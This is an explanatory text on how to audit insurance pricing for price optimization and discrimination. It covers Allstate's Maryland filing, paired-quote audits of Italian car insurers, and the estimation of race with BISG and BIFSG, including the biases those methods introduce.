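Capping gives insurers a better defence. When an insurer replaces its pricing model, many small changes can add up to a large change for some customers, and a cap spreads that change over several renewals. Suppose a customer pays 100, the new model indicates 150, and the insurer caps increases at 20%. The customer pays 120, then 144, then 150. Another customer with the same indicated price who already pays 140 goes straight to 150. For two renewals, these customers pay different prices for the same risk only because they paid different prices before.

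The NAIC accepts this and says that caps can be in the public interest. Its draft bulletin for states does not restrict capping when insurers apply it "on a group basis". An ordinary cap has the same limit for everyone, and premiums reach the indicated price within a few renewals. If the limit depends on how likely each customer is to leave, the insurer is adjusting for retention, whatever it calls the rule. So an auditor should ask what the limits are, which customers get each one, and how many renewals it takes to reach the indicated price.

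### Which states restrict it

At least 22 states and the District of Columbia have declared price optimization unlawful or warned insurers against it. The Consumer Federation of America's May letter, *Ban on Price Optimization in Insurance as introduced by Senator Moss* (2026), lists the District and 19 states: six in the West (Alaska, California, Colorado, Montana, Nevada and Washington), four in the Midwest (Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri and Ohio), five in the Northeast (Connecticut, Maine, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and Vermont) and four in the South (Delaware, Florida, Maryland and Virginia). Michigan, Texas and West Virginia bring the total to 22. Other counts are lower, partly because people disagree about what to include. New York, for example, told insurers in 2015 that the practice could violate its law but did not ban it.

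Most of these restrictions are bulletins, in which a regulator explains how it reads existing law. Maryland issued the first in October 2014. Texas followed in September 2026, and its governor's office announced that the state would act against insurers that use the practice (Lollar, 2026, *Governor Abbott Reminds Insurers Of Price Optimization Ban Under Texas Law*).

Michigan has gone further and passed a statute. *Michigan warns price optimization is not permitted* (Sugrim, 2024) reported that the state's regulator had already issued a bulletin in 2024 and that insurers had to attest in their filings that they did not use price optimization. The bill's first version defined the practice as varying premiums for reasons "unrelated to risk of loss". Insurers worried that a broad ban could also prohibit discounts they offer to match a competitor, according to Michigan Public's *Bill to ban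 basing insurance rates on consumer behavior heads to state House* (2026). A House amendment narrowed the definition to basing charges on a customer's price tolerance in a way that produces adjustments "not actuarially justified". The Senate agreed, and the governor signed the bill on September 21, as *2026 Senate Bill 1013 / Public Act 98* (2026) records. Under that wording, proving a violation requires evidence of a gap between price and cost, in addition to evidence that the insurer used a demand model.

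Sources disagree about whether any insurer still uses price optimization. West Virginia's insurance commissioner wrote in October 2026 that some "may be" using it, but gave no reasons when Rabb asked for them (*Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*, 2026). The Insurance Information Institute told Rabb that no US property and casualty insurer uses it. Douglas Heller of the Consumer Federation of America told Michigan Public that insurers may have renamed it, for example as a "retention model". An auditor can avoid the dispute over names by asking whether any model used to set prices predicts how customers will behave rather than how much they will cost to insure.

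### Allstate's Maryland filing

Outsiders rarely see both the indicated price and the charged price for individual customers. The best exception is a 2013 Maryland filing by Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers. State regulators asked for more detail, and in 2014 Allstate supplied figures for 92,792 policies. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, found the figures in a public database and analysed them with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports in 2020.

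For each policy, the filing gave three six-month premiums: the *current premium*, which the customer was paying; the *indicated premium*, which Allstate's new risk model supported; and the *selected premium*, which Allstate proposed to charge. Allstate arrived at the selected premium using a factor called Complementary Group Rating, whose values filled a table of 1,101 pages. It set these values partly with retention models, which estimate how likely customers are to stay after a price change. In Towers Watson's terms, this looks like hybrid optimization.

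More than half of the customers were paying more than their indicated premium, but none would have received a discount of more than half a percent. One customer was paying $6,149.75 against an indicated $1,795.52, and Allstate proposed to take off $5.83. Even with the full half percent off at every renewal, and no other changes, reaching the indicated price would have taken about 123 years. Another 45.5% of customers would have had increases, which Allstate capped at about 5%. The remaining 1,831, or 2%, would have had increases of between 9.5% and 20%.

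The last two groups differed mostly in their current premiums. Every customer with a large increase was already paying at least $1,883.97, more than double the median. The new model's indicated increase also had to be at least $381. The Markup illustrated the pattern with two 32-year-old men in one county and two 42-year-old women in another.

| Customer | Current | Indicated | Selected | Proposed increase | Selected as share of indicated |
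|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | $2,617 | $3,185 | $3,140 | 20% | 99% |
| Second man | $814 | $992 | $854 | 5% | 86% |
| First woman | $3,611 | $4,776 | $4,317 | 20% | 90% |
| Second woman | $1,885 | $3,052 | $1,971 | 5% | 65% |

The two men needed nearly identical increases to reach their indicated premiums, 21.7% and 21.8%. One would have received almost the full increase at once, while the other would have kept a 14% discount. All four people would have paid less than their indicated premiums, so none was overcharged in the ordinary sense. The problem under the legal test is that the gaps differ so much.

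The men are a slightly imperfect comparison, however. Their increases match in percentage terms, but the first man was due about $568 and the second about $178. The second man fell short of both thresholds, so comparing the two can't show which threshold mattered. The women were each due about $1,166. The second woman was over both thresholds, though she exceeded the first by only about a dollar, and Allstate still capped her increase near 5%. She was one of 200 such exceptions, roughly a tenth of everyone who met both conditions. The rule The Markup found closely approximates what Allstate did, but it fails near the cut-off.

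### Fitting a simple model to the outputs

The Markup found the rule by fitting simple models to Allstate's proposed prices. A simple model that describes the outputs of an opaque one is called a surrogate model. The first was a regression:

$$\text{selected} \approx -34.51 + 0.94 \times \text{current} + 0.12 \times \text{indicated}.$$

For two customers with the same current premium, a $100 difference in indicated premium changed the selected premium by only about $12. The formula accounted for 99.4% of the variation in selected premiums. It gives about $850 for the second man, which is nearly right, but about $2,800 for the first, who would have paid $3,140. An auditor who checked only the overall fit would have missed the customers with large increases, because they were too few to affect it much. The Markup noticed them only by plotting the formula's errors.

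The second surrogate was a decision tree. The Markup sorted customers into three classes (decrease or no change, small increase, large increase) and gave the tree the current premium, the indicated change, the age, gender and insurance history on the policy, and the income and racial majority of the customer's zip code. It fitted the tree to 80% of the policies and tested it on the other 18,544. A tree at most three questions deep classified 99.69% of them correctly.

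That figure makes the tree look a little better than it is, because large increases were so rare that a tree that never predicted one would still have scored about 98%. Better evidence is that the tree identified 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data, with only seven false alarms. Someone could reproduce nearly all of the 1,101-page table's sorting by asking three questions.

A surrogate shows which facts are enough to predict a model's outputs, but the model may have used different ones. Suppose everybody in South buys insurance through an agent and nobody in North does. A tree given only how customers bought their policies would reproduce the prices of 180 and 120 perfectly, even though the insurer's model never received that information. Allstate's retention models, likewise, may not have received the current premium as an input. They used the number of vehicles and drivers on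 a policy, and households with more of both tend to pay more, so the models could have treated expensive policies differently without receiving the premium.

Allstate was also moving customers from an old price to a new one, so the selected premium would have depended on the current premium even under an ordinary cap. The tree was fitted to the final result, so it can't separate the effect of the retention models from the effect of the rest of the process.

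Allstate's filing lists the variables for its two retention models, one for customers who leave at renewal and one for customers who leave mid-policy. "Current Premium" is on both lists. The lists show that the models received this input, and the tree shows that the proposed increases closely followed it. Neither measures how much the increases would have changed if Allstate had altered the current premium in the retention models and left everything else the same.

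### The disapproval and Allstate's defence

Maryland's regulator disapproved Allstate's filing in May 2014. Geoffrey Cabin, who signed the denial letter, objected that Allstate was not limiting increases equally for customers with similar risks, according to The Markup. He specifically named the new algorithm, along with other problems. Public records nevertheless label the filing "withdrawn", and in February 2015 Allstate told regulators in Louisiana that no state had disapproved the method.

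Allstate told The Markup that the proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". It called the analysis misleading because the plan never took effect, but raised no specific objection to the statistics. It had earlier told regulators that its method replaced ad hoc judgment with "uniform, mathematical rigor". Consistency is an advantage and makes a rule easier to audit, but a consistent rule can still charge customers more because they are unlikely to leave.

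The aim of limiting disruption might explain why Allstate raised prices slowly, but not why it held back discounts, since few customers cancel a policy because it has become much cheaper. The Markup estimated the lost discounts at more than $10.5 million in the first six months. In a letter to Georgia's regulators about a later version, Allstate also argued that its changes did not alter its total revenue. That may be true, but the legal test concerns differences between customers, and a company can charge some customers more and others less without changing the total.

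Allstate argued that states had already approved every variable in its algorithm, but Georgia rejected the plan. Rich Piazza, Louisiana's chief actuary, told The Markup that the individual variables were less of a problem than basing premium increases on how likely a customer was to leave. The number of vehicles on a policy is a good input to a model that predicts claims, but in a model that predicts who will leave, it helps the insurer find people who will tolerate an increase. Checking inputs against an approved list is therefore not enough. The auditor also has to find out what each model predicts and check whether each input is justified for that model.

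### An input can pass and still be a proxy

The comparison with cost is good at detecting inputs that reflect willingness to pay, because a customer's patience has nothing to do with claims. It is much worse at detecting proxies for a protected trait. In the two-district example, customers in both districts pay exactly what they cost on average, so the gap is zero and the district input passes the test, even though it is purely a proxy for the group.

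A flat price of 150 would also pass the test, because an insurer that doesn't classify customers by district has a single class with an average cost of 150. Prices of 100 for group A and 200 for group B would pass too if the law did not forbid them, since they match cost more closely than any others. All three tariffs are cost-based, so an auditor can't use the test to choose among them.

States that object to an input for reasons other than cost therefore have to restrict it separately. In November 2026, Missouri proposed one rule that would require actuarial justification for all car insurance rates by 2028 and another that would ban surcharges on drivers who were not at fault in an accident (Romero, 2026, *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*). If such drivers do go on to make more claims, the first rule alone would allow insurers to charge them more. It would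 also allow the South surcharge.

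## Changing one input at a time and comparing the outputs

An auditor without a filing or claims data can still ask an insurer for quotes. In a paired test, also called a counterfactual test, the auditor submits two cases that differ in one input and compares the outputs. If a man and a woman with otherwise identical details get different quotes, and chance can't explain the difference, sex affects the price, regardless of what the insurer has told its regulator.

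Write $f(s,x)$ for the price quoted to a customer with trait $s$ and other inputs $x$. The auditor is checking whether

$$f(s,x) = f(s',x)$$

for all values $s$ and $s'$ of the trait and every $x$. Computer scientists call this condition fairness through unawareness. It is the no-effect claim, so the test detects reliance only in the narrow sense.

### Why a single pair proves little

Prices can vary for reasons unrelated to the customer. Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, and two partners had 437 shoppers add the same groceries to their carts on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. Gizmodo reported that the study found no clear link to the shoppers' demographics, and that Instacart said it assigned customers to price groups at random. An auditor who compared only one man and one woman would probably have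 found different prices and attributed them to sex.

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proves that an auditor who neither controls a system nor has a complete model of it cannot detect its use of an input with certainty. The paper also proves that whether a system uses an input is a question of cause and effect, so auditors can answer it with controlled experiments and statistics.

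The most useful control is to submit the same case twice, separately. Any difference between the outputs of this control pair is noise. Tschantz and colleagues describe an early version in which researchers studying Google's ads posed as one user twice and as a slightly different user once. The researchers attributed a difference in the ads to the change of user only if it was larger than the difference between the two identical visits.

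### The procedure

1. *Choose the profiles.* A profile is a complete set of answers to the application form. The auditor lists a few values for the attribute under test and for other attributes likely to affect the price. A full factorial design uses every combination of those values.
2. *Form the pairs.* Two profiles make a pair if they differ only in the attribute under test.
3. *Randomize the order.* The auditor submits both members of a pair close together and in random order. Otherwise a price rise on Tuesday could fall mostly on the women.
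4. *Run control pairs.* The auditor submits some profiles twice with no changes, spread over the whole period of the test.
5. *Set the tolerance.* Before the first query, the auditor decides how small a difference counts as a tie.
6. *Compare the distributions.* The auditor checks whether the test pairs differ more often, or by larger amounts, than the control pairs.

Some sites adjust their results to a visitor's recent activity, so one query can affect the results of the next if they are submitted close together. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), an audit of Amazon, left 20 minutes between searches because earlier work on Google had found carry-over at gaps of less than 11 minutes. If a site builds up a history for each user, the control has to be a whole account. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) gave each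 control account a twin that performed the same tasks.

The plan should also cover how the auditor will clean the data. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI restaurant recommendations, registered its analysis plan before collecting its main data. In its preliminary results, restaurants listed with outside data providers had higher odds of being recommended, with an odds ratio of 1.70 (1 means no association). After the researchers fixed errors in how they matched restaurant names, the ratio was 0.84 and no longer significant. Insurance auditors face the same risk when they match companies and products across pages of quotes.

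### Two audits of Italian car insurance

Italian car insurance suits this method because the online forms ask for the driver's gender and birthplace, although insurers are not supposed to use either to set prices. European law prohibits pricing by gender. In 2010 a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued his insurer over a 30% surcharge based on his citizenship, and in 2014 the Italian regulator, IVASS, asked companies to stop considering country of birth.

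Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, tested whether drivers' gender and birthplace affected their quotes. In July 2020 the team entered 2,160 profiles on a popular comparison website and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. The queries came in blocks of 12, one for each combination of two genders and six birthplaces, with everything else held constant. The team randomized the order of the queries within each block and the order of the 180 blocks. Each block was supposed to end with a repeat of its first query, but because of a design flaw only the last 71 did.

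Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries. They added marital status, education and profession, and replaced the foreign birthplaces with Morocco and China, whose citizens form the largest African and Asian communities in Italy. The number of queries is the product of the number of values for each of the ten attributes:

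$$2 \times 5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 7{,}680.$$

Both teams counted a difference of up to €5 as a tie. The table shows the results for the cheapest quote on each results page. A positive amount means the driver named first was quoted more.

| Pair | Tied, 2020 | Tied, 2024 | 5th percentile, 2024 | Median, 2024 | 95th percentile, 2024 | Mean, 2024 |
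|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical profiles (control) | 93% | 98% | €0 | €0 | €0 | €7 |
| Woman / man | 78% | 89% | −€14 | €0 | €6 | €4 |
| Born in Rome / Milan | 23% | 25% | €0 | €8 | €10 | €7 |
| Born in Naples / Milan | 27% | 10% | −€8 | €29 | €538 | €92 |
| Born in China / Milan | not tested | 10% | −€104 | €103 | €395 | €118 |
| Born in Morocco / Milan | not tested | 0% | −€255 | €125 | €539 | €148 |

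The result for birthplace is hard to dispute. Identical profiles received the same quote 98% of the time, while profiles that differed only in whether the driver was born in Morocco or Milan never did, and the median difference was €125. The 2025 paper reports an average surcharge of €200 for Morocco-born drivers in its text, but its tables show €148 for the cheapest quote and €371 for the average of the five cheapest. The effect also varied widely between profiles, and in about one pair in 20 the driver born in Morocco was quoted at least €255 less than the one born in Milan.

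The Rome row shows why auditors should set the tolerance in advance. Only 25% of those pairs tied within €5, but about 90% of the differences lie between 0 and €10. An auditor who chose the tolerance after seeing this small surcharge could report that birth in Rome hardly matters, by picking €11, or that it usually does, by picking €5.

The second audit left out 18-year-olds and residents of Rome and added the new attributes, so the percentages in the first two columns describe different sets of drivers. Comparing them doesn't establish whether insurers relied on gender less in 2024 than in 2020. The safer conclusion is that birthplace still affected prices three and a half years later. Audit findings don't always hold for that long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier studies of the video app after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly.

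### A median of zero

The median difference between women's and men's prices was zero in both audits, but that doesn't prove that an insurer ignores gender. When the prices in 89% of pairs are within €5 of each other, the median difference has to be within €5 of zero, even if every woman in the other 11% pays €1,000 extra. The median can also be zero when gender affects every price, as long as it raises half of them and lowers the other half.

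How often the paired results differed is more informative. The 2024 audit contains 3,840 pairs of a woman and a man, and about 420 of them differed by more than €5. Noise at the rate seen in the controls would explain only about 80 of those differences. So gender affected what some drivers saw, although it didn't consistently favour men or women.

The mean difference would have misled an auditor here too. It was €4 for gender and €7 for the controls, which makes gender look less important than noise. But 98% of the control pairs tied, so the €7 came entirely from a few pairs that must have differed by several hundred euros on average, perhaps because a cheap insurer was missing from one of the two pages.

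Both teams also ran a sign test, which checks whether differences in one direction are more common than differences in the other. For gender and the cheapest quote in 2024, the p-value was 0.72, meaning that an imbalance at least as large would arise by chance 72% of the time. The test considers only direction, and as Fabris and colleagues point out, failing to reject balance doesn't show that the input has no effect. For the average of the five cheapest quotes, the p-value in 2024 was below 0.05, even though the median was still zero. Rondina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither gender had a systematic advantage, which slightly overstates the evidence in the insurers' favor.

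A test of the tie rates themselves would be better. Tschantz and colleagues recommend permutation tests, which require little knowledge of how the system works. The auditor pools the gender pairs and the control pairs, shuffles the labels, and records the gap between the two tie rates. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one, here 98% against 89%.

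### Insurers that don't quote

A customer's profile can also affect which companies make an offer. In 2020, one company never quoted for 18-year-olds, and another always quoted for residents of Rome and Milan but for only 26% of profiles in Naples. On average, 18-year-olds saw 7.1 quotes and 32-year-olds saw 9.8. Noise is unlikely to explain this gap, because identical queries in the control pairs differed by an average of only 0.17 quotes.

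The patterns in 2024 were less consistent. Two of the six companies quoted for everyone. A third made fewer offers to drivers born in Morocco, and a fourth quoted for almost all drivers with the worst claims history and for nobody else. Rondina and colleagues suggest that some companies may seek out risky drivers because they can charge them more.

Missing quotes also explain much of the gender result. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5% of pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by the most. In 84% of them, the company that gave the man his cheapest quote didn't appear on the woman's page. These women paid more because they had lost an offer, and that company may never have calculated a different price for them. An auditor therefore has to count "no quote" as an output, because comparing each company's prices only where both drivers had a quote would have excluded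 these cases.

### How many pairs a rare effect needs

Suppose an input changes the price for only 1% of profiles, and the system has no noise. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen pairs all miss the effect is $0.99^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299 \text{ pairs.}$$

As a rule of thumb, the number of pairs the auditor needs is three divided by the share of profiles affected, so detecting an effect on one profile in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pairs.

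Noise greatly increases the number of pairs this requires. If 2% of control pairs differ anyway, the auditor has to distinguish a 3% rate from a 2% rate. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 3,800 test pairs and as many control pairs. The 2024 audit had enough gender pairs for this. The 2020 audit had only 71 control pairs, too few to measure noise precisely. Five of them differed, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 15%. The gender finding still holds because 22% of the gender pairs differed, but the audit would have missed a smaller effect.

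These figures assume that the auditor draws pairs at random from the profiles that matter. If an insurer surcharges only women over 60, an auditor who tests only pairs aged 25 and 32 will not detect it, however many they test.

An auditor who finds no effect should also show that the test could have detected one. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits language models for exposure to test questions, did this by deliberately leaking questions to a model and running the same audit on it. Outside auditors can't add a surcharge to an insurer's model, but they can also vary an input known to affect the price, such as claims history, and check that the test detects its effect.

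### What goes wrong

Some profiles describe people who don't exist. Fabris and colleagues dropped a sixth of their 2,592 combinations because 18-year-olds in Italy aren't allowed to drive powerful cars. Other profiles are possible but rare. Italian drivers have a claims class from 1 (best) to 18 (worst), and few policyholders are in a class worse than 4, yet half the profiles in the 2024 audit were in class 9 or 18. The €148 surcharge is therefore an average over the profiles tested, and the average for actual Morocco-born drivers in Italy may be larger or smaller.

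A rare profile can still be informative. Italy had 69 Laotian citizens according to official figures, so no insurer could have had meaningful statistics on them. When Fabris and colleagues queried one insurer's own website, drivers born in Laos paid a median of €213 more than drivers born in Milan. Every figure reported for Laos matched the one for Ghana, which suggests that the company put both countries in one category. An insurer had once defended using birthplace as a proxy for where a person learned to drive. That defence doesn't apply here, because the form asked when the driver had arrived in Italy, and the auditors entered a date two years before the driver got a licence.

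Changing one input can also miss an effect that depends on another. For example, an insurer might surcharge foreign-born drivers only if they are unemployed. The 2020 audit would not have caught this, since all of its drivers had jobs. The 2024 audit varied employment, so its data could reveal such a surcharge, but only if the auditors compared birthplaces separately for employed and unemployed drivers. Each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of queries. Adding five to the 2024 design would take 245,760 queries, or nearly a year at the 700 a day that Rondina and colleagues managed.

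Websites may limit how many queries an auditor can run. The comparison site blocked automated queries in 2024, although the team routed them through different internet addresses. The researchers entered some profiles by hand and cut several values from the design, including age 18, which had received the fewest quotes in 2020. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) attributes the limited access in most audits to legal restrictions and uncooperative platforms. AI agents that operate a live site, like those in that paper, can save labour, but a site can block them too. An auditor who has to mix manual and automated queries should submit both queries in a pair by the same method.

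Ordinary customers find it even harder to run the comparison. In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, a driver says that insurers already hold his details under his tax code, so he can't see what someone born elsewhere would pay.

When an auditor collects quotes through a comparison site, a difference could also come from the site rather than the insurer. Fabris and colleagues checked this by repeating part of their test on one company's own website in December 2020, with 288 queries and 24 controls. The median surcharge for drivers born in Ghana was €213 there and €243 on the comparison site, and on each site about 80% of gender pairs received identical prices. At that company, the birthplace surcharge therefore came from the insurer. Four of the nine companies didn't seem to use gender or birthplace, so insurers can evidently do business without them. The check covered only the prices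 of a single product that always appeared in the relevant results, so it can't establish whether the site or the insurers were responsible for the missing quotes.

### A model that passes and still uses a proxy

The two-district model never receives the customer's group as an input, so it passes a paired test on group even though its whole price difference is a proxy effect. Changing the district changes the price, but the auditor can't tell why from the quotes.

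Citizens Advice, a British charity, ran into this problem with real quotes when it commissioned 649 test purchases in 2021, using six invented customers in eight postcodes. According to the trade outlet Insurance Business, prices did not differ significantly between customers with different names, but they did between areas. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where most residents were people of colour. The insurer Direct Line said in Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* that people of different ethnicities with the same postcode and risk profile would pay the same. That is probably true, but the two-district insurer could truthfully make the same claim.

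The UK's Financial Conduct Authority followed up with data that no outside tester could get. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, analysed 6.1 million policies, including the claims costs that insurers had predicted for each one. In Luton, where 43% of residents are from minority ethnic backgrounds, a gap of almost £300 shrank to £28 after adjusting for predicted claims, the customer's age, whether the area was urban and policy features.

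This is good evidence that the area differences mostly follow expected cost, which the charity's eight postcodes could not have shown. It is much weaker evidence about proxies, because the same adjustment would also remove the whole gap between the two districts.

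## Estimating race or another trait that nobody recorded

The Financial Conduct Authority compared areas, so it couldn't establish what people of different ethnicities pay within one area. For that, an auditor needs to know each customer's ethnicity, which the company often hasn't recorded. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, with exceptions that include mortgages and voluntary self-tests. Another exception covers small-business loans, where lenders must comply with data-collection rules from January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Insurers generally don't collect race either, according to the *Report on Market Conduct Examination* from DISB, the insurance regulator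 in Washington, DC.

When nobody has recorded race, auditors estimate it from names and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, trace the use of these estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013, when federal agencies ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million. Republican congressional staff later called the method "junk science".

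Federal demand for such estimates has since fallen. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a rule effective July 21, 2026 removes disparate impact as a basis for liability in lending, and that the CFPB had already stopped using it in supervision. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that a lawsuit seeks to overturn the rule. Insurance regulators have moved the other way. Colorado's draft test for life insurers prescribes a method for inferring the trait, and New York lets insurers use any accepted method.

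### From a name and address to a probability

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share the customer's surname and updates it with the customer's address. For surname $s$ and area $g$, it gives each racial group $r$ a score,

$$w_r = P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r),$$

and divides that score by the total for all groups to get the probability that the customer belongs to $r$:

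$$\text{probability of } r = \frac{w_r}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $P(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to group $r$, and $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of the group's national population that lives in area $g$. The second term is easy to confuse with the area's racial mix.

Suppose 30% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black American is six times as likely as a white American to live in the customer's neighbourhood. The probability that the customer is Black is

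$$\frac{0.30 \times 6}{0.30 \times 6 + 0.70 \times 1} = \frac{1.8}{2.5} = 0.72.$$

A factor of six corresponds to a neighbourhood with roughly equal numbers of Black and white adults, because white adults outnumber Black adults in the US by almost six to one.

Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies one more term into each score, $P(f \mid r)$, the share of group $r$ with first name $f$:

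$$w_r = P(r \mid s) \times P(f \mid r) \times P(g \mid r).$$

If the customer's first name is twice as common among white people, the probability falls from 0.72 to 1.8/3.2, or 0.56.

The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applications, for which lenders do record race, in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). BISG assigned a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant of another race 95% of the time. The equivalent figure for American Indians was only 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

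The test left out 12% of the applications, nearly all because the surname wasn't on the Census Bureau's list, which covers names held by at least 100 people. Those omissions aren't random. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) note in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* that the surname files miss many minority names because fewer people have them.

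An auditor must then decide how to use a probability like 0.72. One option is to label everyone above some threshold as Black. In the CFPB's sample, an 80% threshold labelled 5,210 people as Black, of whom 4,630 were. But the sample contained 11,871 Black applicants, so the rule missed 61% of them. Another option is to give each person the most likely label. The CFPB used the probabilities as weights, so our customer counts as 0.72 of a Black customer and 0.28 of a white one.

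### The independence assumption

Multiplying the terms is valid only if surname, first name and address are unrelated among people of the same race. For example, knowing that a Black customer is called Jones must not make any neighbourhood more likely. The assumption fails whenever relatives with the same surname live near each other. Suppose Black people with our customer's surname cluster in that neighbourhood, so that the ratio for this name is twelve rather than six. The correct probability is then 0.84, and BISG's 0.72 is too low.

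Broad racial categories cause the same problem. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that the census category "Asian" combines groups with different surnames who live in different places, so an Asian person called Gupta is more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern US. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) reduces the error by adding counts of surnames by location from state voter lists.

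The method also assumes that the customers resemble the population in the census tables. Mortgage applicants don't, and BISG's estimate of 14,262 Black applicants in the CFPB's sample was about 20% too high.

Even so, McCartan and colleagues report that BISG's probabilities are usually close to correct. The bigger problem for an audit is that good guesses about individuals can still produce a bad estimate of the gap between groups.

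### How errors shrink a gap

Go back to groups A and B, whose members cost the insurer 100 and 200. Suppose that 80% of the people an auditor labels B truly belong to B, and so do 10% of the people labelled A. The averages for the two labels are

$$0.8 \times 200 + 0.2 \times 100 = 180, \qquad 0.1 \times 200 + 0.9 \times 100 = 110.$$

The auditor measures a gap of 70 when the true gap is 100. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two percentages, which here is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. An auditor who knew both percentages could divide the measured gap by 0.7 to recover the true gap of 100.

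That correction works only if the people with wrong labels are typical of their true group, and they often aren't when the labels come from addresses.

### How errors enlarge a gap

Suppose an auditor of the two-district insurer knows only where customers live, and labels everyone in South as B and everyone in North as A. Group B pays 36 more than group A on average (168 against 132). The labels are right for 80% of customers in each district, so by the rule above, the measured gap should be 0.6 × 36, or about 22. But the auditor finds a gap of 60, because everyone labelled B pays 180 and everyone labelled A pays 120. The members of A mislabelled as B are exactly those who live in South and pay South's price.

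Weighting helps with prices but not with costs:

| Gap between B and A | True | With labels | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 36 | 60 | 36 |
| Cost to the insurer | 100 | 60 | 36 |

The weighted price gap is exact because everyone in a district pays the same price. But costs differ between groups within a district, and weighting misses that part of the cost gap. With either method, the estimated price gap equals the estimated cost gap. An auditor would therefore conclude that the groups' prices differ by exactly as much as their costs, when the true cost gap is almost three times the true price gap.

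The North Carolina data in Xin and colleagues' paper show the same enlargement with real people. The state's voter file includes each voter's name, address and self-reported race. Xin and colleagues take the 1,851,858 voters with driving licences in the 100 zip codes with the most voters, and assign each one the average monthly car insurance premium for their zip code, age group and gender. The premiums are for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then use BIFSG to label each voter with their most likely race.

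The labels were about as accurate as in the 80/10 example: 73.9% of voters labelled Black had reported being Black, and so had 10.7% of those labelled white. (Accuracy looks worse from the other side. BIFSG labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% of them as white.)

To separate the two effects, Xin and colleagues first isolated the shrinkage. They replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race and compared the results across inferred races. They then repeated the comparison with the original premiums. The table gives each group's premium gap with white voters in dollars a month.

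| Group | Reported race | Shrinkage alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Wrong race labels alone would have cut the Black–white gap by 36%, but the gap with inferred race was 29% too large. It was still too large after adjusting for age, gender, and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, at $2.27 with inferred race compared with $1.74 with reported race. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the adjusted gaps were nearly the same with inferred race as with reported race.

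In the paper, BIFSG's overcount of Black voters rose by about 22 for every 100 Black voters a zip code had beyond the number expected from the statewide rate. (The paper defines the error with the opposite sign, but its regression results fit only this reading.) The errors that remained after adjusting for this relationship were still correlated with premiums.

These premiums vary only by zip code, age and gender, so location matters more than it would in a real insurer's prices, which also depend on things like driving record and credit. The study is convincing evidence that inferred race can exaggerate a gap, but the 29% figure shouldn't be applied to other audits.

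In other settings, shrinkage has the larger effect, and the estimated gap is too small. McCartan and colleagues used the same state's voter file to measure how much more often Black voters register as Democrats than white voters do. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, and the most common BISG estimate was 24.1. Black and white neighbours often register with different parties, which an estimate that relies on addresses can't detect.

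It is harder to tell whether DISB's examination overstated or understated the racial gap in premiums. It labelled drivers in Washington by their most likely race under BIFSG and found average annual premiums of $1,031 for Black drivers and $705 for white drivers, a gap of $326. The city bans pricing by territory, which removes the most direct way for neighbourhood errors to enlarge the gap, but credit scores and home ownership may also vary by neighbourhood. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) complained that a draft didn't report how many records the method lost to missing or unmatched names and addresses. The final report gives a count for addresses, 94% of which could be located.

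### Correcting the estimate with surnames

McCartan and colleagues offer a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Suppose that in one neighbourhood 72% of people with one surname are Black, compared with 22% of people with another, and that the average premiums for the two surnames differ by $10. Under this assumption, the 50-point difference in the share of Black customers accounts for the $10, so the gap between Black and white customers there is $20. BIRDiE combines many such comparisons. Its estimate of the party gap was 48.5 points, far closer to the truth than 24.1.

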